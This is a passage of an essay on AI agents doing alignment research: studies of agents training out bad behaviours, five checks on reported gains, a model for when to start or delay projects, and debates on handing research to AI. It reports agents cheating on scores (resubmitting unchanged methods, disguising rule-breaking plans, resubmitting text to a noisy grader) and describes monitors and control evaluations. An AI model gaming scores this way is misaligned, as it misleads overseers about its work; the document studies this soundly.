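*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study published by Anthropic in August 2026, dealt with several of these weaknesses. Agents were asked to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score. They kept trying for up to 48 hours.

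The score was harder to game than the PGR. For each of three to five benchmarks, a separate program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent couldn't score well by improving one benchmark and neglecting the others. Shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.34, where an ordinary average would give 0.47, and a single share of zero makes the whole score zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

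The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for the models' own reward hacking. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though the largest had 14 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on one of the behaviours. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down a training method, which Anthropic's team implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the researchers covered, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

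The researchers never saw a score, so they could not improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The scoring rules made this a severe disadvantage, because an idea that failed on one benchmark or slightly damaged the model scored zero. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. For deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people 20%, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. Against the best human proposal, the agents' margin was only 20%, and both methods used the same basic idea of training the model to answer under pressure as it would without it. The study is good evidence that 150 scored attempts beat one unscored attempt. Chen and colleagues say much the same, and suggest that people should choose the benchmarks and refine what the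 agents find.

They also tested whether human ideas made useful starting points. Thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that began from the literature alone. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, which seems to contradict the April finding about separate directions. On resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), teams with five ideas began with the equivalent of about 3.7 equally popular types of method out of eight, and teams sharing one idea began with about 2.8. That difference disappeared within roughly twenty attempts, and by the second half of the run all the teams were working on little more than one type. The August comparison used seven teams of each kind on one problem, whereas April's used one team of each kind. Separate starting directions take almost no effort to set up, so they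 are still worth trying, but they probably won't keep agents working on different methods for long.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet was optimising for that audit, so its 65% may include some tuning to the test.

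Another model monitored the agents by reading the records of all 1,601 attempts, and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In most of the others, it had imitated a benchmark in its training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true number could be higher, because the monitor relied partly on agents stating their intentions in their written reasoning. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating by the model running these agents, but is less confident about future models.

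### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 two problems that no program could score. The problems were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data tables a model is working on no longer resemble the ones it can handle. For each question, an agent got six days, $3,000 of model use, additional processor time and web access. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission.

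They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in only for matters such as a fault in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

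The agents' first hypotheses were good and resembled the ones the authors had started with. But the agents tested ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped the ideas when the results were weak. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but committed to a direction after five. The other abandoned six approaches within fourteen hours and, with 110 hours left, began arguing that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the resulting paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

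Both agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. The AI reviewer they used never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal objections among many trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, where a person might have started again. Both runs ended with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

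Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when experiments contradicted them, and reported negative results honestly. So a researcher who gives agents a problem without a score risks getting honest, competent work that isn't worth reading, whereas the risk with a scored problem is that the agent raises the score in a way that means nothing.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the manuscripts, and they had already settled on their own approaches. They are also co-authors of the study, and some of its core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in similar ways, although that agent spent its $3,000 in two days instead of leaving it unused. Newer models may do better. Still,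 the same model produced useful methods for Chen and colleagues and poor papers for Kirgis and colleagues, so much of the difference in results must come from the type of problem and the feedback the agents received.

### Five checks on a reported gain

Suppose a team of agents tries 150 versions of sparse attention and reports one that loses no accuracy. A researcher can work through five checks, starting with the ones that take the least effort.

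The first is to score the winning version on test data that the agents have never seen and cannot query. This catches tuning to the test, and it also catches luck, because a lucky version loses its advantage on new data. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used had about 200 examples each. At that size, a model whose true accuracy is 50% will typically score about 3.5 points above or below it by chance. Among 150 equally good versions, the best would on average score about nine points too high if their luck were independent. In practice the versions share many of their errors, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

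Preparing hidden data takes much more work than processing it, because someone has to find suitable data and make sure that it measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for every benchmark they considered, and stored the hidden data under an account that the agents could not read. Once a researcher has used a hidden set to choose between methods, the winner's score on that set is no longer unbiased. Chen and colleagues therefore used their hidden benchmark to pick a method and a separate automated audit to test it. Hidden data from the same source as the visible data may also contain the same accidental patterns. In the April experiment, some of the agents' shortcuts in mathematics and code also worked on the harder test questions that Wen and colleagues had set aside.

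Testing on a second dataset, from a different source and preferably of a different type, catches more of those shortcuts. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, agents saw only a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material that a model is reading). Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two others, so the model got worse on one of them. Three larger teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a single benchmark, and their winning methods produced almost no improvement on average on unseen benchmarks. Giving agents several datasets from the start and keeping one back is therefore better than giving them only one. A training run on a second dataset may take only an hour or two for a small model, but in some fields no suitable second dataset exists and somebody has to build one.

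This check should also cover what the method was not supposed to change. Chen and colleagues tested mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, and reported that their methods largely preserved general ability. But instruction-following scores fell for all ten behaviours, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed because the tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. For sparse attention, the researcher would want to test performance on short texts, with enough of them to detect a three-point loss if a loss that size matters.

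Trying the method on a larger model catches gains that depend on the weaknesses of a small one. Training time rises roughly in proportion to a model's size when the data stay the same, so repeating a half-hour run on a model 4.7 times larger takes a little under two and a half processor-hours. Almost anyone can afford that, but most groups can't afford to repeat the run at the scale of a commercial model, where the April method gave no measurable gain. The check also can't recover a method that agents discarded because it failed on a small model, even if it would work on a larger one.

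The fourth check is to read the transcripts, the records of what the agents wrote and did. A transcript can reveal that the winner was the fortieth rerun of the same code, which doesn't show up in a test score. But at ten minutes each, 1,601 transcripts would take one person 33 working days. Chen and colleagues had a model read them all and a second pass confirm what it flagged. They also made each agent describe its method before training, in a short paper that a person can read in minutes. They froze the text, so the agent couldn't rewrite its reasons after seeing the result, and had another model compare it with the code.

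People who read the logs often misjudge what happened in a run, according to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions in about 16 hours, in increasingly impenetrable jargon. After one run, the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. A closer look showed that one agent had abandoned its work to copy a competitor's and another had made more than ten near-identical submissions to exploit noise in the score. A researcher who dismissed another run entirely had missed stretches of real work in it. The team now copies an agent's conversation partway through a run and asks the copy what it is trying to achieve. The team concedes that the copy could lie, but has found the answers surprisingly frank.

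The last and most time-consuming check is for a person to replicate the main result. Rerunning the agents' code takes about an hour of attention and shows only that the code produces the reported number. If the sparse attention never switched on in the original run, it won't in the rerun either. Rewriting the central part of the code from the written description catches that kind of error, and also shows whether the description is complete and whether anyone in the group understands the method. This can take days, so it makes sense only for a result that other work will depend on. As a quicker substitute, a reader of the Arcadia post proposes having a second agent build the method from the first agent's instructions and scoring only the second version. This would expose missing details, though two copies of the same model may well misread an instruction in the same way.

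All five checks test whether a gain is real. The two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study might have passed most of them, because the experiments were reproducible and the agents reported them honestly. Judging whether the work answered the research question required people who had spent months on that question.

### Whether the bottleneck has moved

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. In their employer's summary, this is only something that could happen. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) makes a similar claim about science in general. It recounts how the microbiologist José Penadés described a problem to the company's Co-Scientist system. Within two days, the system returned a top-ranked hypothesis that matched the one his team had spent most of a decade working to prove.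 The laboratory work needed to prove such a hypothesis still takes about as long as before. This limits AI research less than microbiology because AI experiments run on computers, and Google DeepMind mentions mathematics and computer science as partial exceptions for that reason.

The claim covers both designing a test before the agents start and checking their results afterwards. In the April experiment, checking the results was easy. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. Designing the test was difficult. They put substantial effort into making the data hard to game and still had to keep repairing it.

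The August study also suggests that better tests would help more than longer searches. For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues took methods from different points in the ranking and ran them through the independent audit, in which lower scores are safer. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the top-ranked method 2.1. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the mid-ranked one. If this pattern holds more widely, much of the agents' later searching improved the ranking score and little else. Chen and colleagues leave that question open because they audited only four methods for each behaviour.

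The time spent checking depends on how many results need it. With an automatic score, a researcher can check just one of the 150 versions of sparse attention. If the first four checks take half a day each and the replication takes two days, the illustrative 20-day project takes 12.6 days with agents instead of 8.6, and the speed-up falls from 2.3 to 1.6. Checking becomes almost half of the researcher's own work. This estimate somewhat overstates the loss, because a careful researcher would have done some of the same checks without agents.

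Without an automatic score, an expert has to judge every result. Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because reviewing took days. The agents, however, were limited by a lack of ideas rather than by slow reviewing. Their AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the drafts were not good enough, but the agents failed to think of anything better to do. On open-ended questions, then, good ideas were still scarce in mid-2026, at least after the first ones had failed. The study can't show whether AI reviewers can recognise a good paper as well as reject a bad one, because both papers were bad.

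Agents may also take over part of the evaluation work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving methods for evaluating AI research. Arcadia's team saw a small example of this in one run, where the score was useless because submissions reached the maximum immediately. The agents noticed this, built harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods. The team calls this project by far the most successful of its three, and a repeat run went much the same way. In another project, a language model graded the agents' essays, and the agents worked out that the grades were noisy and repeatedly resubmitted the same text to try for a higher one.

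Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to be cautious about leaving the checking to agents. Training rewards a model for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Agents that share training data and parameters are likely to miss the same errors, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who worked separately.

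## Deciding whether to start a project now or wait for better tools

A researcher who finds that today's agents can't handle a project could do it by hand or wait until the agents improve. Agents improve so quickly that waiting sometimes gets the project finished sooner, and more often saves labour. Researchers can use the waiting calculation to decide whether to start a particular project now or later.

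### Starships and slow computers

The calculation comes from writing about interstellar travel. Barnard's Star is about six light years away, and a ship travelling at 150 kilometres a second would take 12,000 years to reach it, according to the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams. The crew would probably find it long settled by people who had left centuries later in faster ships, but if every generation waited for faster ships, nobody would ever leave.

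Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this problem an incentive trap and showed that if travel speed grows steadily, there is a best date to leave. If speed doubles every 100 years, a crew that waits 690 years can make the trip in 100 and arrives after 790. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) gives Kennedy's best date as about 635 years from now, with a trip of 145 years. That crew arrives after 780 years, ten years before the crew that waits 690.

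In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues calculated when it helps to wait for a faster computer. The computing power available at a given price was doubling every 18 months, so someone with a 40-month calculation could wait two years, buy a new computer and finish at about the same time as someone who had started at once. They found that, at that rate, waiting never helps with a calculation that takes less than 26 months. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) estimates a similar limit of 14 to 15 months for training AI models, because a longer run would be overtaken by one that started later with better hardware and algorithms.

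In January 2025, an AI safety researcher extended the argument to research in a LessWrong post, *You should delay engineering heavy research*. The researcher had made a New Year's resolution not to work on a bigger project without a clear reason for doing it now. The post suggests assuming that total coding time halves each year, so a project delayed by two years would take a quarter of the engineering time. It recommends that researchers write down, before starting anything large, why it has to happen this year and not in two years.

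The post also audits five papers that the researcher worked on in 2024. Three seemed well timed. One showed how to steal part of a commercial language model, and security flaws are usually worth publishing straight away. Another was a survey that people use as a reference, and the third reported a finding about how models refuse requests, which other teams soon built on. The remaining two came too early. One reported on a prompt-injection competition whose platform took a lot of work to build, and its results described models that were already out of date. The other was a 56-page paper on checking AI forecasters for consistency, written before good AI forecasters existed. The researcher thinks a quick 15-page version might have been more efficient.

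The researcher concluded that half of the papers were mistimed, rounding up from two in five. This is one person's assessment of their own work, made soon after finishing it. But a later version of the competition paper would have taken less work, and it would also have studied models that people were still using, a benefit of waiting that has no equivalent in space travel.

### Projects that keep the speed they start with

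Let W be the number of years the work would take with today's tools, and h the number of years in which better tools halve the working time. W already includes whatever help today's agents give. If a researcher waits t years and then works at the speed available on the starting day, the finish comes after

T = t + W × 2^(−t/h)

The first term grows by a day for each day of waiting, while the second shrinks. At the beginning it shrinks by W × ln 2 / h days for each day of waiting, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Waiting brings the finish forward only if that is more than one day, which means that W has to exceed h/ln 2. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, derived this threshold for spacecraft, and the 26 months that Gottbrath and colleagues found is 18 months divided by ln 2. Above the threshold, the best moment to start is when the saving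 has fallen to exactly one day per day:

t = (h/ln 2) × ln(W × ln 2 / h)

The work left at that point always takes h/ln 2, however large the project was originally.

If h is one year, as the post assumes, the threshold is 1.44 years, or about 17 months. A three-year project finishes soonest if it starts 1.06 years from now. The work then takes 1.44 years and ends 2.5 years from now, six months earlier than if it had started immediately and with less than half the labour. Any start between 6 and 21 months from now finishes within two months of that date.

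Most papers take much less than 17 months of work, so a researcher should start most of them immediately, even if they have to keep using the tools they had on the first day. The sparse-attention project, at 20 days, is far below the 17-month threshold.

### Projects whose tools improve along the way

Most research projects don't keep the speed they start with, because researchers can adopt better tools partway through. A researcher who begins writing code in January can switch to a better agent in March. The LessWrong post concedes that early choices don't constrain a project much if language models can rewrite the old code. Long training runs largely do keep their starting speed, as do studies that must use one version of a model throughout to keep their results comparable.

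In this second case, the researcher's speed after t years is 2^(t/h) times today's, and it keeps rising during the work. Adding up the work done between the start at t and the finish at T, and setting the total equal to W, gives

T = h × log₂(2^(t/h) + W × ln 2 / h)

The project always finishes soonest if it starts now. With h at one year, a three-year project takes 1.62 years if it begins today. If it begins a year from now, it finishes 2.03 years from today but uses only 1.03 years of labour. By waiting, the researcher gets the result five months later but saves seven months of work.

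The starship argument no longer applies here, because a project started later would not finish before one started earlier. The researcher has to choose between getting the result earlier and saving labour, which requires knowing what each is worth. If getting the result a month earlier is worth about as much as saving a month of labour, the best time to start this project is again after 1.06 years. If it is worth twice as much, the best time to start is within about three weeks.

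Saving labour only helps researchers who have another use for the time. The post assumes that AI safety researchers usually do, because they have more half-developed ideas than they have time to try. A student with one project and no other plans would gain seven months of free time but finish the paper later.

Researchers can't choose a start date by minimising labour alone, because every further delay reduces the labour required. A project started after two years would take 0.6 years of work, and one started after three would take 0.33. A researcher who cared only about saving effort would fall into the incentive trap and never start.

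### The part of the work that never gets faster

Agents did not speed up about a third of the 20-day project. Suppose the three-year project has the same proportions, so one year of its work never gets faster and the other two years do.

If the project keeps its starting speed, only the two faster years count towards the threshold. The best wait falls from 1.06 years to less than six months, and the project finishes after 2.91 years, so waiting saves one month. If half of the project never gets faster, waiting saves less than a day.

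If the tools improve during the project, a researcher who starts now still finishes first, but the order of the work begins to matter. Doing the slow year of work first and the rest afterwards takes 1.76 years. The opposite order takes 2.25 years, because the researcher spends the early months on work that better tools would soon have made quicker.

| Three years of work at today's speed, h = 1 year | Start | Finish (years from now) | Labour (years) |
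|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays as it was at the start | Now | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Speed stays as it was at the start | After 1.06 years | 2.50 | 1.44 |
| Tools improve during the work | Now | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Tools improve during the work | After 1 year | 2.03 | 1.03 |
| Tools improve, but one year of work never gets faster and comes first | Now | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Tools improve, but one year of work never gets faster and comes first | After 1 year | 2.43 | 1.43 |

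The slow part also makes waiting less worthwhile. Starting a year later delays the result by eight months and saves four months of labour, compared with a five-month delay and seven months saved without the slow part.

The same numbers apply to two separate projects, one that takes a year whenever it is done and one that would take two years with today's tools. Doing the one-year project first finishes both after 1.76 years, but the result of the other project arrives six months later than if it had gone first. For a researcher with several ideas, waiting mostly means doing projects in a different order, with little idle time.

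Researchers can't always do the slow part first. The training code has to exist before a model can be trained, so the wait for processors comes late. But researchers can start early on finding suitable data, recruiting people for an experiment and working out what would count as an answer.

### Choosing a value for h

The obvious place to look for h is METR's time horizons, because they come with a published doubling time. That figure depends on the period chosen. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer history. Used as h for the three-year project that keeps its starting speed, they give very different finishing times:

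| h | Shortest project worth delaying | Best start for three years of work | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 days | 6.4 months | After 11.1 months | After 17.5 months |
| 185 days | 8.8 months | After 12.4 months | After 21.2 months |
| 210 days | 10.0 months | After 12.8 months | After 22.8 months |
| 365 days | 17.3 months | After 12.7 months | After 30.0 months |

Faster progress barely changes the best time to start a project of this size. It makes waiting more useful but also shortens the wait needed, and the two effects nearly cancel out. For any value of h, the best wait is at most W/e, or about 37% of the time the work would take today. A researcher therefore can't justify putting off a one-year project until 2029 by saying it would finish sooner.

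If a project can adopt better tools along the way, faster improvement in those tools mainly reduces the labour. If tools double the speed of work every 135 days, a project that would take three years with today's tools takes almost exactly one year if it starts now. Starting a year later would reduce the work to four months, but the project would finish four months later.

A doubling time is a poor substitute for h because it tracks the length of task an agent can finish, while h tracks how long a researcher takes to complete a whole project. When the horizon doubles, the researcher can hand over work in pieces twice as long, but each piece takes longer to check, and the processors run no faster. If the agent already did the coding well enough, another doubling may save no further time.

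Benchmark horizons may also be growing faster than those on real work. Naam finds that the gap between OpenAI's internal data and the extrapolated benchmark trend is widening every month. If he is right, a researcher who takes h from the trend will overestimate the benefit of waiting. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure as they improve.

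A doubling time of 135 days would make the horizon about 6.5 times longer in a year, but METR's study of Anthropic put the company's acceleration at only 1.9 times. If 1.9 is even roughly how much faster the company's research has become in a year, then h for the whole process is closer to 12 months than to four and a half. Anthropic also has better internal models than most researchers can use. The post's assumption of one year was about coding only, and coding has probably sped up faster than that. For whole projects, one year looks like a reasonable, possibly optimistic, guess.

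A researcher also has to decide which improvements to count. The limit of 14 to 15 months on training runs counts progress in both algorithms and hardware. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* works through a version that counts hardware alone. If hardware efficiency grows at a rate g of 0.281 a year, the best run length is 1/g (equal to h/ln 2), or about 3.6 years. Similarly, a group that can't afford the newest agents shouldn't base its h on the progress seen by people who can.

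The best source for h is the group's own records. If a job of a familiar kind took ten days last November and six days this November, then h is 12 months divided by log₂(10/6), or about 16 months. One pair of jobs gives a noisy estimate, so five or six pairs would be much better. Estimating h separately for different kinds of work is also worthwhile. David Demitri Africa tentatively estimates that well-defined mathematical and theoretical work is being automated 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. He based this on benchmark scores that newer models have since surpassed, so the lag may have shrunk.

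### Reasons to start now

The formulas treat a result as equally useful whenever it arrives, which is rarely true. Some results are useful only if they arrive before somebody makes a decision. The post's example is research on the properties of current AI systems that informs ongoing policy discussions. Finding vulnerabilities is also time-sensitive, because an attacker may find them first.

A deadline can still leave room for delay. If the decision is two years away and tools improve during the work, the three-year project can start as late as eleven months from now and still finish in time. Starting that late leaves no time to redo a failed experiment, so a cautious researcher would start sooner. If the project would miss the deadline even if it started today, the researcher has to shrink it or drop it.

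Ideas also take time to spread, which is a reason to start early. A paper that introduces a new research problem is useful when other people take up the problem, and they need months to read the paper, argue about it and try things. If that takes a year and the decision is two years away, the work has to finish within one year. Even if it started today, it could then include at most the equivalent of 1.44 years of work at today's speed. According to the post, this reason applies only to researchers who have existing credibility or a concrete plan for reaching the right audience. Without either, an early paper may have no more influence than a late one.

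Research that unblocks other people should usually come early too, because delaying it holds up everyone who needs it. A reader of the post extended the starship analogy, pointing out that the work to do before the best launch date is improving propulsion. For a research group, this could mean building test data that several later projects will need.

A researcher who starts now also learns from doing the work. A reader of Centauri Dreams had run a computation for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine. By the time of the discussion, a three-year-old $400 home computer could have done it in under two hours. But the reader says they would have learned nothing from it in 1982 without writing and testing the code. The LessWrong post's author also reports being a stronger researcher after a year that included the mistimed papers. Learning is a good reason to start now if the skill will last, but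 a weak one if the project mostly teaches how to work around faults in this year's agents.

People who wait for better tools also need time to learn how to use them. He and colleagues found that developers' gains from AI took months to build up. If someone puts off the three-year project for 1.06 years and then spends three months setting up and learning the new tools, they lose half of the six-month gain. If setup and learning take six months, they lose all of it. A researcher who has used agents on small projects in the meantime will lose less, so postponing one large project is safer than avoiding agents until they are good.

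### Waiting too long

One reader of the post worried about waiting past the best moment to start without noticing. For projects that keep their starting speed, a small error in timing delays the finish only slightly, but the delay is much longer if progress stops. Someone who waits 1.06 years for tools that never improve finishes the three-year project after 4.06 years, losing more than a year in the hope of saving six months. On those numbers, waiting saves time on average only if the chance of such a stall is below about one in three. A researcher who keeps testing new agents and starts as soon as they stop improving would lose less.

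*Simulations* (2012), a discussion of the pitfalls of computer simulation, includes the same waiting calculation and warns that Moore's law, the seemingly dependable doubling of computing power every 18 months, is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Kennedy argued that leaving earlier may be better if growth rates change, and that voyagers shouldn't delay in the hope of a sudden breakthrough. An AI researcher makes that mistake by waiting for a particular future model that is supposed to make the project easy.

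Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card and, Infobae reports, 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card. METR's later figure was higher still. A researcher who relies on the older forecasts and schedules a project for two years from now may find that another group has already done it in a few weeks.

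Another group can publish first even if a researcher starts right away. A separate team independently did much of the model-stealing work and published a week after the post's author and colleagues did. Competition gives researchers who need the credit a reason to hurry, but those who only want the question answered have a reason to work on something nobody else will do.

If everyone waits for faster computers, computers may stop improving, because sales of the slow ones fund the development of the fast ones. This is less of a worry with AI agents, since AI companies will keep developing them whether or not a particular research group postpones a project. Waiting is a greater threat to the knowledge that a field builds up by trying things. Researchers using a good agent in 2028 will still need somebody to have noticed which questions were worth asking, and people often notice this while doing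 a project that seemed premature.

### A written test

The post recommends writing a brief case for each significant project, which should take less than an hour. Most of the questions need only a sentence or two.

1. What will the project find out, who will act differently because of it, and by what date do they need it? Subtract the time the result will take to reach them.
2. How long would the work take with today's tools, and how much of that will never get faster?
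3. How long did a similar job take a year ago, and how long does it take now? Use the ratio to estimate h, or assume one year if there are no records.
4. Will the project keep the tools it starts with? If so, consider waiting only if the part that gets faster exceeds 1.44 × h, and never wait longer than 37% of that part. If the tools can change along the way, starting now finishes first, and the only reason to wait is to save labour.
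5. What will the researcher do with the saved labour? If there is no definite answer, start now.
6. Which part could begin this month anyway? Good candidates are the slow part, a small pilot and anything that teaches a lasting skill.
7. On what date will the project start even if the tools have not improved, and what would make the researcher drop it before then?

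## Choosing what kind of research to do before AI can do more of it

The waiting calculation deals with one project at a time. A researcher who could do several kinds of research also has to consider which kinds AI agents will take over first and which will still need people. People in AI safety, the field that tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, have debated this most fully. Many of them expect AI to do most of the remaining work, and some think they have only a year or two to prepare.

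### Work that later automation depends on

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, worried that he was working on the right problems too early. He studied interpretability, which is research into what goes on inside a model, and mechanistic anomaly detection, which means detecting when a model reaches an answer through an unusual internal process. He expected AI to be able to do a good part of this work eventually, and he thought people could plausibly use the first such AI systems safely before the work was finished. If he is right about both, he should leave the work until AI can speed it up.

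He suggested two better uses of the time. One is work needed to use those early systems safely, such as control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would stop a model that tried to do damage. The other is work that AI will be slow to speed up but that people will need to align later, stronger systems. The best choice would be work that is hard to hand over safely but makes other work easy to hand over.

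In his example, from interpretability, an agent could propose thousands of explanations of how a model adds two numbers, but somebody has to define what makes an explanation good. Causal scrubbing, one attempt at a definition, treats an explanation as a claim about which internal activity matters, scrambles the activity that supposedly doesn't, and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. Inventing a definition like this may be hard for AI, but once people have one they trust, agents can search for explanations that satisfy it.

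Jenner had two doubts about his own argument. It is hard to come up with good definitions without experiments, so someone who gives up interpretability experiments may also get worse at deciding what an explanation should be. He also didn't much trust his forecasts of what AI would automate early, which is a reason to stay fairly close to the research he would have chosen anyway. Another researcher added that doing the work by hand gives people a feel for how to automate it. Jenner agreed but pointed out that a researcher who runs experiments to support a definition will choose different experiments, and a different number of them, than one who wants the results for their own sake.

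### Agendas for AI to finish

Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) defends research that people have no hope of finishing before very capable AI arrives. For example, agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they make decisions, could take decades of human work to produce anything practical. Someone with short timelines, who expects very capable AI in three years, would normally drop it.

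Nesov argues that AI can continue an unfinished research agenda, and that having one gives people something definite to assign to it. Without an agenda, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to research. He therefore recommends making as much partial progress as possible now, and clearing up confusions, even on problems that look hopeless. The argument applies even for someone who is certain that AI timelines are short.

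Nikola Jurkovic replied that somebody in charge must then choose to pursue the agenda. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, their agents probably won't work on it, and the early human effort will be wasted. Jurkovic therefore advised researchers with long-term agendas to work on their credibility and on a widely accepted account of how the research would help, and to build the credentials and contacts that would get them hired to supervise agents.

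John Wentworth disagreed, arguing that as long as one leading company sells its best models, anyone can use them for any research agenda. He thought researchers should therefore learn to use AI well and not worry about persuading executives. Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies control most of the compute and would keep more of it for themselves once AI could do research. Thane Ruthenis added that they might stop selling their strongest models, and that a 90-day lead could become a huge gap in ability if progress sped up.

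So far, a group outside the AI companies can get its research agenda tried, but only on a small scale and perhaps not with the best model. Kirgis and colleagues used a commercial model on two questions of their choice without needing anyone's permission. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the agents inside the companies as the real frontier of AI capabilities. It reports that OpenAI's research organisation now uses 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work.

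Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but estimated that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. He argued that it takes time away from work on existing systems or policy, and that the agenda could be mistaken, in which case AI would inherit the mistake. He also suspected that people who like this research were looking for reasons to continue it. The factor of ten is a guess, but the objection about time is serious because Nesov shows only that unfinished theory has some value and doesn't compare it with the alternatives.

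A later objection, from *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), is that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that takes over is itself the last piece of alignment research people do. If that AI isn't aligned, the research agenda it receives won't help. This is a good argument against planning to hand over all the work, but Nesov's proposal also works if people stay involved and check the results. One person who replied to Nesov concluded from this that, if AI help is close, the most important things to prepare are a way to verify that an approach works and early evidence about whether it can.

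### Building safety pipelines now

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thinks researchers should use AI for safety work now rather than later. He distinguishes automating a pipeline, where AI carries out a process that people designed, from automating research, where AI also supplies the ideas. When he made the argument, he thought models were already good enough to automate many pipelines, but he was much more sceptical that they could automate research.

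One of his pipelines would improve monitors, the models that watch other models for bad behaviour. AI would generate many complicated tasks in which a model might misbehave in a way that is easy to check afterwards, such as leaving a particular string in a file. A simple program could check whether the monitor had flagged the right cases, and agents could keep adjusting the monitor's prompt and training data. Whenever a better model came out, the group would plug it into the same pipeline and get a better monitor.

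Hobbhahn favors building pipelines now, even though they take a lot of engineering that better agents may soon do in a fraction of the time. He expects later AI to make almost all of this preparation obsolete, but he wants the head start of a few months so that each generation of models can help make the next one safer. He also recommends writing down many well-specified research projects in advance, especially ones that agents could run in parallel, because good project descriptions will be scarce once projects take little effort to carry out.

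Pipelines of this sort now exist. *ReSI* (2026) describes a loop in which agents develop safety training suited to a model's known weaknesses and keep an update only if it passes a fixed test that covers several measures. The fixed test prevents the agents from redefining success, but it also limits their improvements to what it covers. Somebody has to decide what belongs in the test, which is the sort of work Jenner wanted people to do first.

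### Two models of early human work

Much of this disagreement is about how human work done now combines with AI work done later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 post, contrasts two models. In the additive model, a problem needs a certain amount of work, and it doesn't matter who does it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's research, so the AI's useful output depends on how well those people understand the problem.

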